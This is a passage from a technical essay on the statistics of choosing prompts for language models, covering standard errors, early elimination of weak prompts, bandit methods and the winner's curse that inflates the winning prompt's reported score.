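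For each example, the difference between the prompts is 1 if only the first is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 otherwise. Let *d* be the share of examples on which one prompt is right and the other wrong, and *δ* the difference in accuracy. The squared differences average *d*, so the variance is *d* − *δ*² and the standard error is:

SE of the difference = √((*d* − *δ*²)/*n*)

The table applies these formulas to two prompts with accuracies of about 60%. The last two columns assume that the prompts disagree on 10% of examples and that one has a true accuracy 3 points higher than the other. Standard errors are in percentage points.

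| Examples | SE of one score | SE of the difference, separate examples | SE of the difference, same examples | Chance of choosing the better prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.3 | 24.5 | 11.1 | 59% |
| 32 | 8.7 | 12.2 | 5.6 | 70% |
| 128 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 2.8 | 86% |
| 440 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 98% |

The last column assumes that a coin toss settles ties. With 32 examples, the better prompt scores higher about 60% of the time, ties 20% of the time, and scores lower 20% of the time.

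A 3-point difference equals two standard errors when *n* is 4 × (0.10 − 0.03²)/0.03², or about 440 shared examples. If the prompts were tested on separate examples, each would need about 2,100. Even with 440 shared examples, a true 3-point difference would measure less than two standard errors about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level takes about 860 shared examples.

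*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied that stricter standard to published model rankings. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, four of the nine comparisons between adjacent models in the top ten didn't meet it. Kotawala also warns that a common shortcut, which adjusts a sample-size formula meant for separate examples, is wrong by about a factor of two when the scores are close.

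The 10% disagreement rate is an assumption. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is accuracy. At 60% accuracy, the two models would disagree on about 24% of examples, and a 3-point difference would need more than 1,000 examples to reach two standard errors. Two prompts for the same model may disagree less often than two models do, and an evaluator can count the disagreements. Large differences need far fewer examples. If one prompt is 20 points better and the two disagree on 30% of examples, 26 examples are enough to reach two standard errors.

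### True few-shot learning

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho tested how well a few examples can guide the choice of a prompt. Earlier papers had reported that models could learn a task from a handful of examples, but many had used much larger labelled sets to choose the prompts. Perez and colleagues proposed counting every labelled example used for any decision, including the choice of prompt, the training settings and the way the model produces its answers. By this rule, a method that puts five solved examples in a prompt and uses 1,000 more to choose the prompt's wording has used 1,005 examples, so a fair comparison would be with a model trained on all 1,005.

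They tested nine models, from 82 million to about 175 billion parameters, on the LAMA facts. Each of the 41 relations had an average of 12 candidate prompts, including back-translated and mined ones from Jiang and colleagues. The five labelled examples per relation served both as solved examples in the prompt and as the data for choosing among prompts. There were two main selection criteria:

- **Cross-validation** leaves out each example in turn, puts the other four in the prompt, and averages −log *P*(correct answer) over the examples left out.
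- **Minimum description length** calculates the same average, but each example comes after only the examples that precede it in the prompt.

Both criteria select the prompt with the lowest average. Each criterion was averaged over all 120 possible orders of the solved examples, since their order affects the answers.

Both criteria did slightly better than choosing at random, but they closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one, and their choices remained 5 to 7 points below the best. With the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random choice. The best prompt was the one with the highest held-out accuracy, so its score is probably somewhat too high and the comparison may be a little harsh.

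The choices were also unreliable. For models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, cross-validation picked a prompt that was better than average only about 56% of the time. Across all model sizes, choosing a prompt this way had about a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by around 13%. With the largest GPT-3 model, the loss reached 40% in one case out of 20.

Perez and colleagues then tried to fix this by penalising prompts whose results varied with the order of the examples, testing other selection criteria, and using more computation. None clearly helped. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 40, which they tested on the models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, didn't clearly help either. That is surprising, because eight times as many examples should cut the standard error by almost two thirds. The extra examples also went into the prompt, which may have made its wording less important.

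The results were similar on three classification tasks with only three or four prompts each. On CB, the chosen prompt had a 20% chance of lowering the largest model's accuracy by 15%. The criteria also failed to choose good settings for fine-tuning with 32 examples. Over eight tasks, random settings averaged 73.9%, settings chosen by cross-validation averaged 73.0%, and the best settings averaged 77.2%. In a preliminary test, cross-validation needed more than 2,000 to 3,000 examples to choose better-than-average settings on two tasks, and even 9,000 weren't enough on a third.

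### Whether stronger models change the finding

Later experiments with stronger models still give little reason to trust a choice based on five or ten examples. In *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (2025), Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues scored 250 prompts for Llama 3 8B on GSM8K. They repeatedly drew random samples from 1,319 selection examples, picked the prompt that scored best on each sample, and checked it on a separate test set. With 10 examples, the chosen prompt was often far from the best on the test set, and this was still true to some extent with 50 and 100.

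Results with GPT-3.5 are more encouraging. In *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested several methods for choosing among 30 prompts. They found that with about 30 scored answers per prompt, even the simplest method did about as well as the others, and concluded that all the methods could find the best prompt. But they focused on 12 of 47 tasks, leaving out those on which every prompt scored close to 0% or 100%, and choosing is easier when the candidates differ a lot.

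Neither experiment repeats the 2021 test on the leading models of 2026. A stronger model can change how much the prompts' scores differ, but the formulas for the standard error stay the same. If one prompt leads the model to misunderstand the task, a few dozen examples will probably reveal it. Telling apart sensible rewordings whose scores differ by two or three points takes as many examples with a stronger model as with a weak one, if the disagreement rate is the same.

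### Which score to use

Accuracy measures what the evaluator usually wants to know, but prompts often tie when there are few examples. It also gives a narrow miss the same score as a completely wrong answer.

**The probability of the right answer** is a finer score than accuracy. Perez and colleagues used it because accuracy on five examples would have produced many ties. But a prompt can raise this probability without producing more correct answers. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and the more probable one is taken as the model's answer. In the invented example below, a model answers four such questions with different prompts.

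| Prompt | Probability of the right answer | Accuracy | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.01 | 75% | −1.53 |
| B | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0% | −0.80 |

Prompt B scores higher on log probability, even though it gets every question wrong, because the model was confidently wrong about one question with prompt A. Log probability is therefore safer as a tie-breaker between equally accurate prompts than as a replacement for accuracy. It also isn't available when a model returns only text, and the probability of a short answer may reveal little about a model that reasons at length first.

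**Graded scores** help when answers can be partly right, but the choice of prompt may depend on how the evaluator weights different qualities. *Textual User Taste* (2026) compares seven versions of a prompt for writing profiles of people's tastes, using language models as judges. The longest version scored highest for factual accuracy and coherence, while a shorter one scored highest for specificity. A judge can also be biased, for example towards longer answers, and will favour prompts that produce them. Adding examples makes the score more precise but doesn't remove the bias. The evaluator therefore needs to compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with human ones, separately for each leading prompt, because the judge's errors may differ between prompts.

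**Repeated sampling** has the model answer each question several times and averages the results. Wang separates two sources of error: the choice of questions and the randomness of the model's answers. If *V*q is the variance due to the questions and *V*a the variance due to the answers, then with *n* questions and *k* answers to each:

SE = √((*V*q + *V*a/*k*)/*n*)

Sampling more answers per question reduces only the variance that comes from the answers. Suppose the variance of 0.10 in the earlier comparison consists of 0.04 from the questions and 0.06 from the answers. With 32 questions, the standard error of the difference is 5.6 points with one answer per question and 4.0 with five. It can't fall below 3.5 with any number of answers. If the evaluator has unused labelled questions, using the same number of calls on those gives more information.

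When there are no more labelled questions, asking each one several times and averaging the scores can still help a lot. In a typical comparison of two models that Wang gives, on a 164-question programming test called HumanEval, the smallest statistically significant difference is about 11 points if the models' average scores are compared, and 8 if their results are compared question by question. Averaging over many answers to each question as well reduces it to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging helps most when answers vary a lot between runs. At low temperature, which makes a model's answers less random, the choice of questions can be the larger source of error.

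Repeated answers to the same question are not independent examples. Counting five answers to each of 32 questions as 160 examples would give a standard error of 2.5 points instead of 4.0. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. To handle reworded versions of the same question, the paper itself resamples whole questions rather than single answers.

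### Dropping weak prompts early

Most searches described earlier score every candidate on the same number of examples, which wastes calls on prompts that are clearly bad. APE instead drops weak prompts in stages, and successive halving does this on a fixed schedule. Each round uses the same number of model calls, so after the worse half of the prompts is dropped, the rest can be scored on more examples. This schedule starts with 16 prompts and a budget of 512 calls. The last column again assumes 10% disagreement.

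| Round | Prompts | New examples for each | Calls | Total examples for each | SE of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 128 | 8 | 11.2 points |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 128 | 24 | 6.5 points |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 128 | 56 | 4.2 points |
| 4 | 2 | 64 | 128 | 120 | 2.9 points |

Dividing the 512 calls equally among the 16 prompts would test each on 32 examples. This schedule tests the two finalists on 120 examples each. Testing all 16 prompts on 120 examples would take 1,920 calls, so the schedule uses 73% fewer, provided the program keeps each prompt's earlier results and adds them to the later ones.

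The main risk is eliminating a good prompt in the first round. Suppose one prompt is really 10 points better than another, and the two disagree on 20% of examples. On eight examples, the better prompt scores lower 13% of the time and ties 29% of the time. It only has to finish in the top half to survive, but a few unlucky answers can still eliminate it permanently.

Racing also drops prompts early, but the timing depends on their scores so far. *CAPO* (Zehle, Schlager and colleagues, 2025) scores all remaining prompts on one block of examples at a time. It drops a prompt when more than *m* others are significantly better in a statistical test, where *m* is the number of prompts to keep. Prompts with similar scores are therefore tested on more examples. Racing saved an average of 44% of the evaluations. *CAPO* doesn't correct for the number of tests it runs, because a stricter threshold would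 eliminate fewer prompts early. Without the correction, it is more likely to drop a good prompt by chance.

CAPO also beat rival prompt searches in 11 of 15 comparisons. But this is weak evidence that racing chooses better prompts, because CAPO adds solved examples to its instructions, and these examples greatly improved performance when Zehle and colleagues tested the parts separately.

### Prompt choice as a bandit problem

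Shi and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. Each prompt is like a machine with an unknown average payout, and scoring one answer is like playing the machine once. The goal is to find the best prompt before the model calls run out, a problem known as best-arm identification with a fixed budget. Many bandit methods instead try to maximize the total payout while they learn, so they keep returning to machines that already look good. A prompt search doesn't need high scores during its trials, because the scores are only used to identify the best prompt.

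The TRIPLE framework applies existing methods for this problem, including successive halving. In the main test, it had 150 calls for 30 prompts, an average of five per prompt. At that budget, successive halving makes its first cut after testing each prompt only once. With GPT-3.5, the chosen prompts still scored 15% higher on average than those chosen by dividing the calls equally, and 5% higher than those chosen by a standard bandit method that maximises reward during learning. These are relative gains, so a 15% gain would raise an accuracy of 40% to 46%.

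TRIPLE's advantage over equal division shrank as the number of calls per prompt grew. With 10 calls per prompt, a version of TRIPLE that can drop a prompt after any answer was 9.7% ahead, and two versions that also use similarities between prompts were 13.5% and 17.4% ahead. With 20 calls, the last two were still about 8% ahead. With 30, all the methods were about equal.

### Predicting scores from similar prompts

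With 150 prompts and 100 calls, a search can't test every prompt, but it can use the results of tested prompts to estimate the scores of untested ones, as MIPROv2 and ReElicit do. TRIPLE measures how similar two prompts are by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces from the text. In this test with GPT-3.5, TRIPLE's two similarity-based versions chose prompts that scored 21% and 28% higher than those found by an earlier prediction method.

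Schneider and colleagues combine prediction with early elimination in a method called HbBoPs. Its statistical model, a Gaussian process, estimates each untested prompt's error rate and how uncertain that estimate is. HbBoPs then tests the prompt with the largest expected improvement:

EI(*prompt*) = E[max(*e*best − *e*(*prompt*), 0)]

Here *e*best is the lowest error rate so far, and *e*(*prompt*) is the unknown error rate of the untested prompt. A prompt can have a large expected improvement because its predicted error is low or because the prediction is very uncertain.

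To reduce the risk of dropping a good prompt in the first round, HbBoPs uses Hyperband, which runs successive halving several times with different starting numbers of prompts and examples. In Schneider and colleagues' example with 80 selection examples, the first run starts by testing eight prompts on 10 examples each, and the last tests four prompts on all 80. If no prompt appears twice, the complete schedule covers 22 prompts with 980 calls, instead of the 1,760 needed to test each prompt on all 80 examples.

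The comparison covered ten tasks and three models. Each task had 250 candidate prompts, made by pairing 5 instructions with 50 sets of solved examples, and each method had enough model calls to test 25 of them fully. The table shows the test error of the chosen prompt on a scale where 0 is the best candidate and 1 is the worst.

| Method | Normalised test error |
|---|---|
| Random choice of prompts to test fully | 0.214 |
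| MIPROv2 | 0.198 |
| TRIPLE with successive halving | 0.159 |
| TRIPLE with predictions from similar prompts | 0.158 |
| HbBoPs | 0.150 |

At the full budget, HbBoPs's small lead over TRIPLE was not statistically significant. At a quarter of the budget, its error was 24% lower than that of TRIPLE's successive halving. Most of the benefit at the full budget therefore seems to come from dropping weak prompts early, and prediction helps more when fewer calls are available.

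Reusing earlier answers when a prompt moved to a larger set also made the search schedule much more effective. So did choosing the final winner only from prompts tested on the whole selection set, because otherwise a prompt with a lucky score on 10 examples could win. Giving all prompts the same examples helped only slightly, and the gain was not statistically significant. This may matter less in the early rounds, when prompts often differ widely in quality, than in a final comparison between two prompts of similar quality.

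### More candidates or more examples

An evaluator with a fixed budget also has to decide how many prompts to generate. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) tested this on a logic task called Web of Lies. A search that generated five revisions at a time and used a selection set to choose among them did significantly better than one that accepted every revision. Using the selection set to accept or reject a single revision brought no significant improvement. On this task, at least, the selection set seems to have helped mainly by finding good prompts among several, rather than by keeping bad ones out.

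*Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) creates many candidates but fully tests only some of them. As in GEPA, a revision must first beat its parent on a few training examples. It then joins the pool and can produce further revisions without a full test. Once the pool holds 100 prompts, the search tests 20 on the whole selection set and returns the highest-scoring one. On five benchmarks and two small models, this raised accuracy by up to 11.22 points over the starting prompt. One of the method's two versions did best in seven of ten comparisons, although GEPA had 30 full tests instead of 20. However, having two versions gave the method two chances to win each comparison.

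One version picked the prompts for full testing at random. The other used a small neural network to predict scores and favoured prompts unlike those already tested. Neither was consistently better. The network may have had too little data to improve on random choice, since it had at most 20 scored prompts to learn from.

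## Why the winning prompt's score is too high

A prompt search returns the candidate with the highest score on the selection set. That score is usually too high, because the best score among many candidates tends to reflect luck as well as quality. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

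A prompt's inflation is its score on the selection set minus its score on held-out examples. Its overstatement is its gain over the seed prompt on the selection set minus its gain on held-out examples. The two differ when the seed's own scores on the two sets differ. *SPLICE* (2026) describes an experiment on the sentiment benchmark SST-5 in which the returned prompt scored 59.9% on the selection set and 56.3% on held-out data, an inflation of 3.6 points. The seed scored 54.0% and 56.2%, respectively. The search therefore seemed to gain 5.9 points but gained only 0.1 on held-out data, an overstatement of 5.8 points.

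### Thirty equally good prompts

Suppose thirty prompts all have a true accuracy of 60%. An evaluator scores them on the same 32 questions, and any two of them disagree on 10% of questions. Each measured score has three parts:

*measured score* = *true accuracy* + *shared error* + *own error*

The shared error comes from the difficulty of the 32 questions. It moves all thirty scores together, so it doesn't affect which prompt wins, and it averages zero over many possible selection sets. The own error differs from prompt to prompt. The difference between two scores contains two own errors, so its variance, 0.10/32, is twice the variance of one. The standard deviation of a prompt's own error is therefore:

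√(0.10/(2 × 32)) = 0.0395, or about 4 points

If the own errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the largest of thirty is on average 2.04 standard deviations above zero. The winner then appears better than it is by:

0.0395 × 2.04 = 0.081, or about 8 points

The winner scores about 68% on average, although its true accuracy is 60%. A seed prompt of the same quality that wasn't among the candidates would score 60% on average, so the search would appear to produce an 8-point gain when nothing had improved. If each prompt had been tested on a different set of questions, the errors would have been larger and the winner's score would have been almost 18 points too high.

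The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of candidates and questions. Inflation is in percentage points.

| Candidates (*k*) | Expected maximum of *k* normal draws | √(2 ln *k*) | Inflation, 32 questions | Inflation, 128 questions | Inflation, 512 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
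| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 12.8 | 6.4 | 3.2 |

The inflation in the winning prompt's score grows slowly as more prompts are tested. With 32 questions, going from 100 prompts to 1,000 adds about 3 points. Using four times as many questions halves the inflation.

The third column is a common shortcut for the expected maximum, but it is really an upper limit. For *k* standard normal draws *Z*₁ to *Z*ₖ and any positive number *t*:

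exp(*t* E[max *Z*]) ≤ E[exp(*t* max *Z*)] ≤ Σ E[exp(*tZ*ᵢ)] = *k* exp(*t*²/2)

Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* gives E[max *Z*] ≤ (ln *k*)/*t* + *t*/2. The right-hand side is smallest when *t* = √(2 ln *k*), where it also equals √(2 ln *k*). The second inequality replaces the largest of *k* terms with their sum, which is a poor approximation when *k* is small. As an estimate of E[max *Z*], √(2 ln *k*) is 62% too large for four candidates, 28% for thirty and 15% for a thousand. For the thirty prompts in the example, it gives an inflation of 10.3 points instead of 8.1.

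### When some prompts really are better

Candidates are seldom equally good, and real differences between them reduce the role of luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies, *e* the standard deviation of their own errors, and *κ* the expected maximum from the table. The share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences is:

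*h*² = *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²)

On average, the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is *κ*√(*s*² + *e*²). A share *h*² of that lead is real, and the rest is luck:

*overstatement* = (1 − *h*²) × *κ* × √(*s*² + *e*²)

Animal breeders use the same reasoning to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. If the thirty prompts' true accuracies also have a standard deviation of about 4 points, *h*² is one half. The winner then scores 11.4 points above the average candidate on the selection set, but its true accuracy is only 5.7 points higher.

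The bias grows if most proposed changes are harmful and only the accepted ones are considered. If a revision is really 4 points worse than the current prompt, and the difference is measured with a standard error of 4 points, the revision outscores the current prompt 16% of the time. When it does, its measured gain is on average 6.1 points too high, because it can win only when the measurement error favors it by more than 4 points.

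### Measuring the winner's curse

Hu and Tang tested the formula on searches in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model received the current instruction and four mistakes and wrote four new versions. The program scored these on a selection set and adopted the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction. It used the same selection set for the whole run, usually 20 rounds. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Hu and Tang measured held-out accuracy on another 600 examples per task.

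Exploratory runs scored every rewrite on the 600 held-out examples. On TREC, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites improved on the seed, which was a single short sentence. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace, depending on the model and task.

To check the formula, Hu and Tang randomly divided the 600 examples into a small selection set and a remainder. They picked each round's best rewrite on the small set and measured its lead again on the remainder. With 16 selection examples, between 1% and 51% of the lead was real. The formula's prediction of that share was off by an average of 6.4 percentage points across all settings and set sizes. The average error fell to 3.4 points when they replaced the normal distribution with the actual spread of the rewrites' effects. But the formula's inputs came from the same data, so this tests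 its form more than its ability to forecast.

A stricter check of the formula used estimates from separate pilot runs. For instructions adopted in the first round, the formula predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 examples and 3.8 with 64. The observed averages were 9.1 and 3.2. The formula was much less accurate for individual settings. With 16 examples, it predicted an overstatement for the smaller model of 5.9 points on TREC and 7.0 on Banking77, but the observed values were 1.9 and 12.9.

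### The pre-registered runs

Hu and Tang fixed the design and hypotheses of their main study in writing before the first run. They drew 600 new held-out examples. They took the mistakes shown to the proposer from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table gives averages over eight runs, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Inflation, 16 examples | Inflation, 64 | Inflation, 256 | Held-out gain, 16 examples | Held-out gain, 64 | Held-out gain, 256 |
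|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

With 16 selection examples, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection set than on held-out data. With 256 examples, the gap was 1 to 5 points. This reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. The problem was clearest in the Banking77 runs with 16 examples, where selection scores rose by 12.5 points on average while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

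An audit after the study found that 12 TREC questions appeared word for word in both the held-out set and the pool that supplied the other examples. Removing them didn't change the main conclusions.

Inflation grew over the rounds. After correction for the seed's own error, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds with 16 examples and 13.6 points from round 11 onwards. Later adoptions added 5.2 points each, less than the 9.7 the formula predicts for fresh questions, probably because a new rewrite has to beat the current instruction's lucky score as well as its real accuracy. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, though they didn't isolate it as the cause.

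The Qwen2.5 models are small and date from 2024, but the pattern also appeared when the search used the newer Qwen3.5-4B and started from an instruction that an earlier search had improved. With 16 examples, reported gains across eight runs averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and 0.2 points. With 256 examples, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing the results of the first half, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory.

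### The same effect in GEPA and MIPROv2

Both of these established searches also choose their final prompt by its selection score. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, which revises prompts based on transcripts of failures, with Qwen3.5-4B as the task model and Qwen3.8-27B as the proposer. The table shows average gains over the seed prompt in five runs, each after 1,000 scored answers.

| Task | Selection examples | Gain on the selection set | Held-out gain |
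|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| TREC | 64 | 24.4 | 19.3 |
| TREC | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Banking77 | 64 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GSM8K | 64 | 3.4 | −0.8 |
| GSM8K | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

On TREC, GEPA found a much better prompt whatever the size of the selection set, but with 16 selection examples, the reported gain was twice the real one. Of the 19.6-point overstatement, 14.1 points came from the returned prompt scoring too high on these small sets, and 5.5 came from the seed prompt happening to score too low on them. On GSM8K, the task model already got 95% right, so there was little room to improve.

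These figures describe the score that GEPA uses to choose a prompt, which a user without held-out data might take as the result. They don't contradict the gains that Agrawal and colleagues published for GEPA, because those came from separate test data.

The formula for the winner's curse underestimated how inflated GEPA's winning score was. In a longer set of runs on TREC with 16 selection examples, GEPA's pool grew to 91 prompts. The formula predicted an overstatement of 14.1 points for the best of the 91, but it was actually 26.5. One reason is that the formula assumes a single selection at the end, while GEPA also uses selection scores to decide which prompts to revise, so luck affects every step.

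MIPROv2 allows a cleaner comparison because it writes all its instructions before the search begins. In almost every pair of runs, the 16-example and 256-example searches chose from the same 16 instructions, so they differed mainly in how precisely they could score them. On TREC, the reported gain was 11.2 points and the real gain 5.8 with 16 examples, compared with 12.1 and 11.4 with 256. On Banking77, the search with 16 examples reported a gain of 5.0 points, but its prompts were 1.6 points worse than the seed. With 256 examples, the reported gain was 2.5 points and the real gain 0.1.

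In three of the ten small-set runs, six to nine candidates tied for the top score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the seed.

### Larger selection sets and stricter rules

A larger selection set reduced score inflation in almost every case, but it led to a better final prompt only on some tasks. The final prompt improved in MIPROv2 and on TREC in the Qwen2.5 runs, where the held-out gain rose by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K, the 1.6-point increase could easily be chance. More precise scores help only if the search has produced good candidates that it would otherwise miss, and on Banking77 the candidates hardly differed.

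A larger selection set also leaves less of a fixed budget for finding new prompts. After 1,000 scored answers, GEPA had found only three prompts with 256 selection examples, and had analysed failures about a tenth as often as with 16. After 2,250 scored answers, the real gains on TREC were 18.5 points with 16 examples, 20.4 with 64 and 19.0 with 256. In these runs, the extra search that the small set allowed seems to have made up for its less reliable choices.

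Demanding stronger evidence before each change might seem a better use of a small set. Hu and Tang compared three such rules with simply adopting any rewrite that scores higher:

- **A significance test** adopts a rewrite only if it beats the current instruction at the 5% level. With 16 examples, almost nothing passed. In eight runs with the 7B model on TREC, the test accepted one rewrite in total, and the average gain was 1.8 points instead of 14.0.
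- **Select, then confirm** chooses the best rewrite on half the examples and adopts it only if it also wins on the other half. Averaged over all four settings, the final instructions were 1.6 points worse than with the simple rule, a difference that could be chance.
- **A pilot-based rule** uses earlier runs to estimate how often rewrites help and how much they differ, and discounts each measured gain accordingly. Its final instructions were 2.1 points worse on average, again not quite significantly, and were clearly worse on GSM8K.

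All three rules helped with single decisions on fresh questions. With 16 examples, the simple rule lowered held-out accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, and the pilot-based rule did 0.77 points better. The advantage disappeared over whole runs on a reused set, possibly because lock-in already makes the simple rule cautious.

Drawing new selection examples in every round makes the search adopt rewrites more readily. In one exploratory comparison with three runs of each kind, the number of adopted rewrites rose from 16 to 33, and the final gain on held-out examples fell from 21.3 points to 14.4.

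### Inflated scores on prompts that are still better

A search can find a better prompt even when the winning score is inflated. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used 24 tasks to choose a prompt for a research agent. On 500 held-out tasks about other topics, the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. This gain was smaller than on the 24 tasks, but clearly real.

The developers of OPRO, which shows the proposer earlier prompts with their scores, defend their search on similar grounds. By default, OPRO chooses prompts on its training examples, without a separate validation set. They report that its training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points above its test accuracy. They argue that overfitting does little harm if all the candidates overfit to a similar extent, because the prompt with the highest training accuracy will still do best on new questions. In two experiments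 with a separate validation set, validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy.

In their results for 23 reasoning tasks with PaLM 2-L, the chosen prompts scored an average of 8.6 points higher in training than in testing. Part of that gap could be due to easier training questions. But for three fixed prompts that played no part in the search, the average difference on the same questions was between −0.3 and 3.7 points. This rough comparison suggests that most of the 8.6 points came from the search.

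The reply is correct that error shared by all the prompts doesn't change their ranking, but it doesn't cover each prompt's own error, which produces the winner's curse. Two curves that rise together over a long search show that large improvements carry over to new questions, but not that the search can pick the best of several prompts whose scores differ by a few points. The reply also applies only to choosing a prompt, so the training accuracy is still unsuitable as a reported result.

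### Which answers change

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026), GPT-5 revised prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini in up to three rounds, with 14 to 32 selection examples. In the 17 runs that returned a revised prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the selection set and 5.2 points on held-out examples, so about two thirds of the apparent gain carried over.

Twelve of these runs improved on the selection set, and three of the twelve got worse on held-out examples. Mitra and Mahmud report two of these losses in detail. On a set of 30 mathematics problems, the new prompt corrected three answers and spoiled four. On 49 legal questions about hearsay, it corrected eight and spoiled nine, although it had gained 12 points on the selection set. Each was a net loss of one question, which could easily be chance.

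The more important part of the hearsay result is that 17 of 49 answers changed. If candidate prompts disagreed on 30% of questions, instead of the 10% in the earlier example, the best of thirty equally good prompts would score about 14 points too high on 32 questions.

The proposer can also inflate a score by writing hints into the prompt. In a diagnostic experiment, Mitra and Mahmud deliberately showed the proposer the test examples, and test accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when the examples were withheld.

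### Choices that make the model worse

Some searches return a worse prompt than the one they started with. *BayesPO* (2026) describes a search that adjusts a prompt to fit six examples. On the Membership task, the new prompt fitted those examples much better, but test accuracy fell from 81% to 49%. The search had added a narrow rule about length, which probably suited the six examples and failed on most others. The same method raised accuracy from 10% to 63% on another task, where the starting prompt tended to make the model extract the wrong letter of a word.

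*MAGE* (2026) reports a similar failure with GEPA. With 30 training examples, GEPA's prompts scored 34.0%, while the unchanged seed prompt scored 62.4%. The paper attributes the loss to overfitting. The test set had only 50 questions, but a 28-point difference is too large to blame on that. It is also larger than one would expect from an unlucky choice among prompts of similar quality, so the revisions must have made the prompts worse without the search detecting it.

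An evaluator can detect such a failure on held-out data by testing the seed prompt as well. Without the seed's score of 81%, a searched prompt that scores 49% may look like a modest success.

### Prompts that fail on a slightly different task

A prompt can also do well on held-out questions from the same source and badly on related ones. In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. They used two kinds of puzzle, one about the order of objects and one about objects that people swap.

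One search, TextGrad, revises a prompt in response to written criticism. Over 12 steps, its prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens. On held-out three-object puzzles, they raised accuracy from 91.0% to 92.2% for ordering and from 84.5% to 89.8% for swapping, but on seven-object puzzles, average accuracy fell from 42.0% to 39.8%.

Fu and colleagues blame narrow rules that accumulate as the search corrects one mistake after another. For a counting task, "list each item before giving the total" applies to every question, while a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables applies to few. They describe a prompt's inefficiency as:

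*inefficiency* = *length in tokens* × (1 − *average scope of its rules*)

A rule's scope is the share of inputs it is relevant to. The program can't measure this directly, so a language model judges whether each edit has made the rules narrower. The paper's method, TextReg, discards corrections that seem tied to particular examples and requests shorter or more general wording when a prompt grows too long or too narrow. Its final prompts averaged 160 tokens and scored 47.0% on the seven-object puzzles. On the three-object puzzles, they scored about two points lower than TextGrad's.

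Length alone doesn't explain the difference. A third method, REVOLVE, produced even shorter prompts, at 131 tokens, and reached only 43.9%.

The experiment also changed the model along with the number of objects. The three-object scores come from the model used during the search, while the seven-object scores are averages over two other models. TextGrad's score could therefore have dropped partly because its prompt didn't suit the new models. When Fu and colleagues used the same model for the search and the test, TextReg still did better than TextGrad on seven-object swapping puzzles, by 3.2 points with one model and 1.7 with another.

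### Why prompts might overfit less than weights

Prompt search has far less freedom than training a model's weights. Weights can take almost any values, but only a small share of possible word sequences make sense as instructions. If few sensible prompts exist, few can fit a large set of examples by luck.

In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023), Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues turned this argument into generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a prompt can do on new data. They worked with CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with a written description of each category. Their search built the descriptions one token at a time, trying every token in a vocabulary of about 49,000.

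Let *r* be a prompt's error on *n* examples, *R* its true error and *k* the number of possible prompts. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every one of the *k* prompts satisfies:

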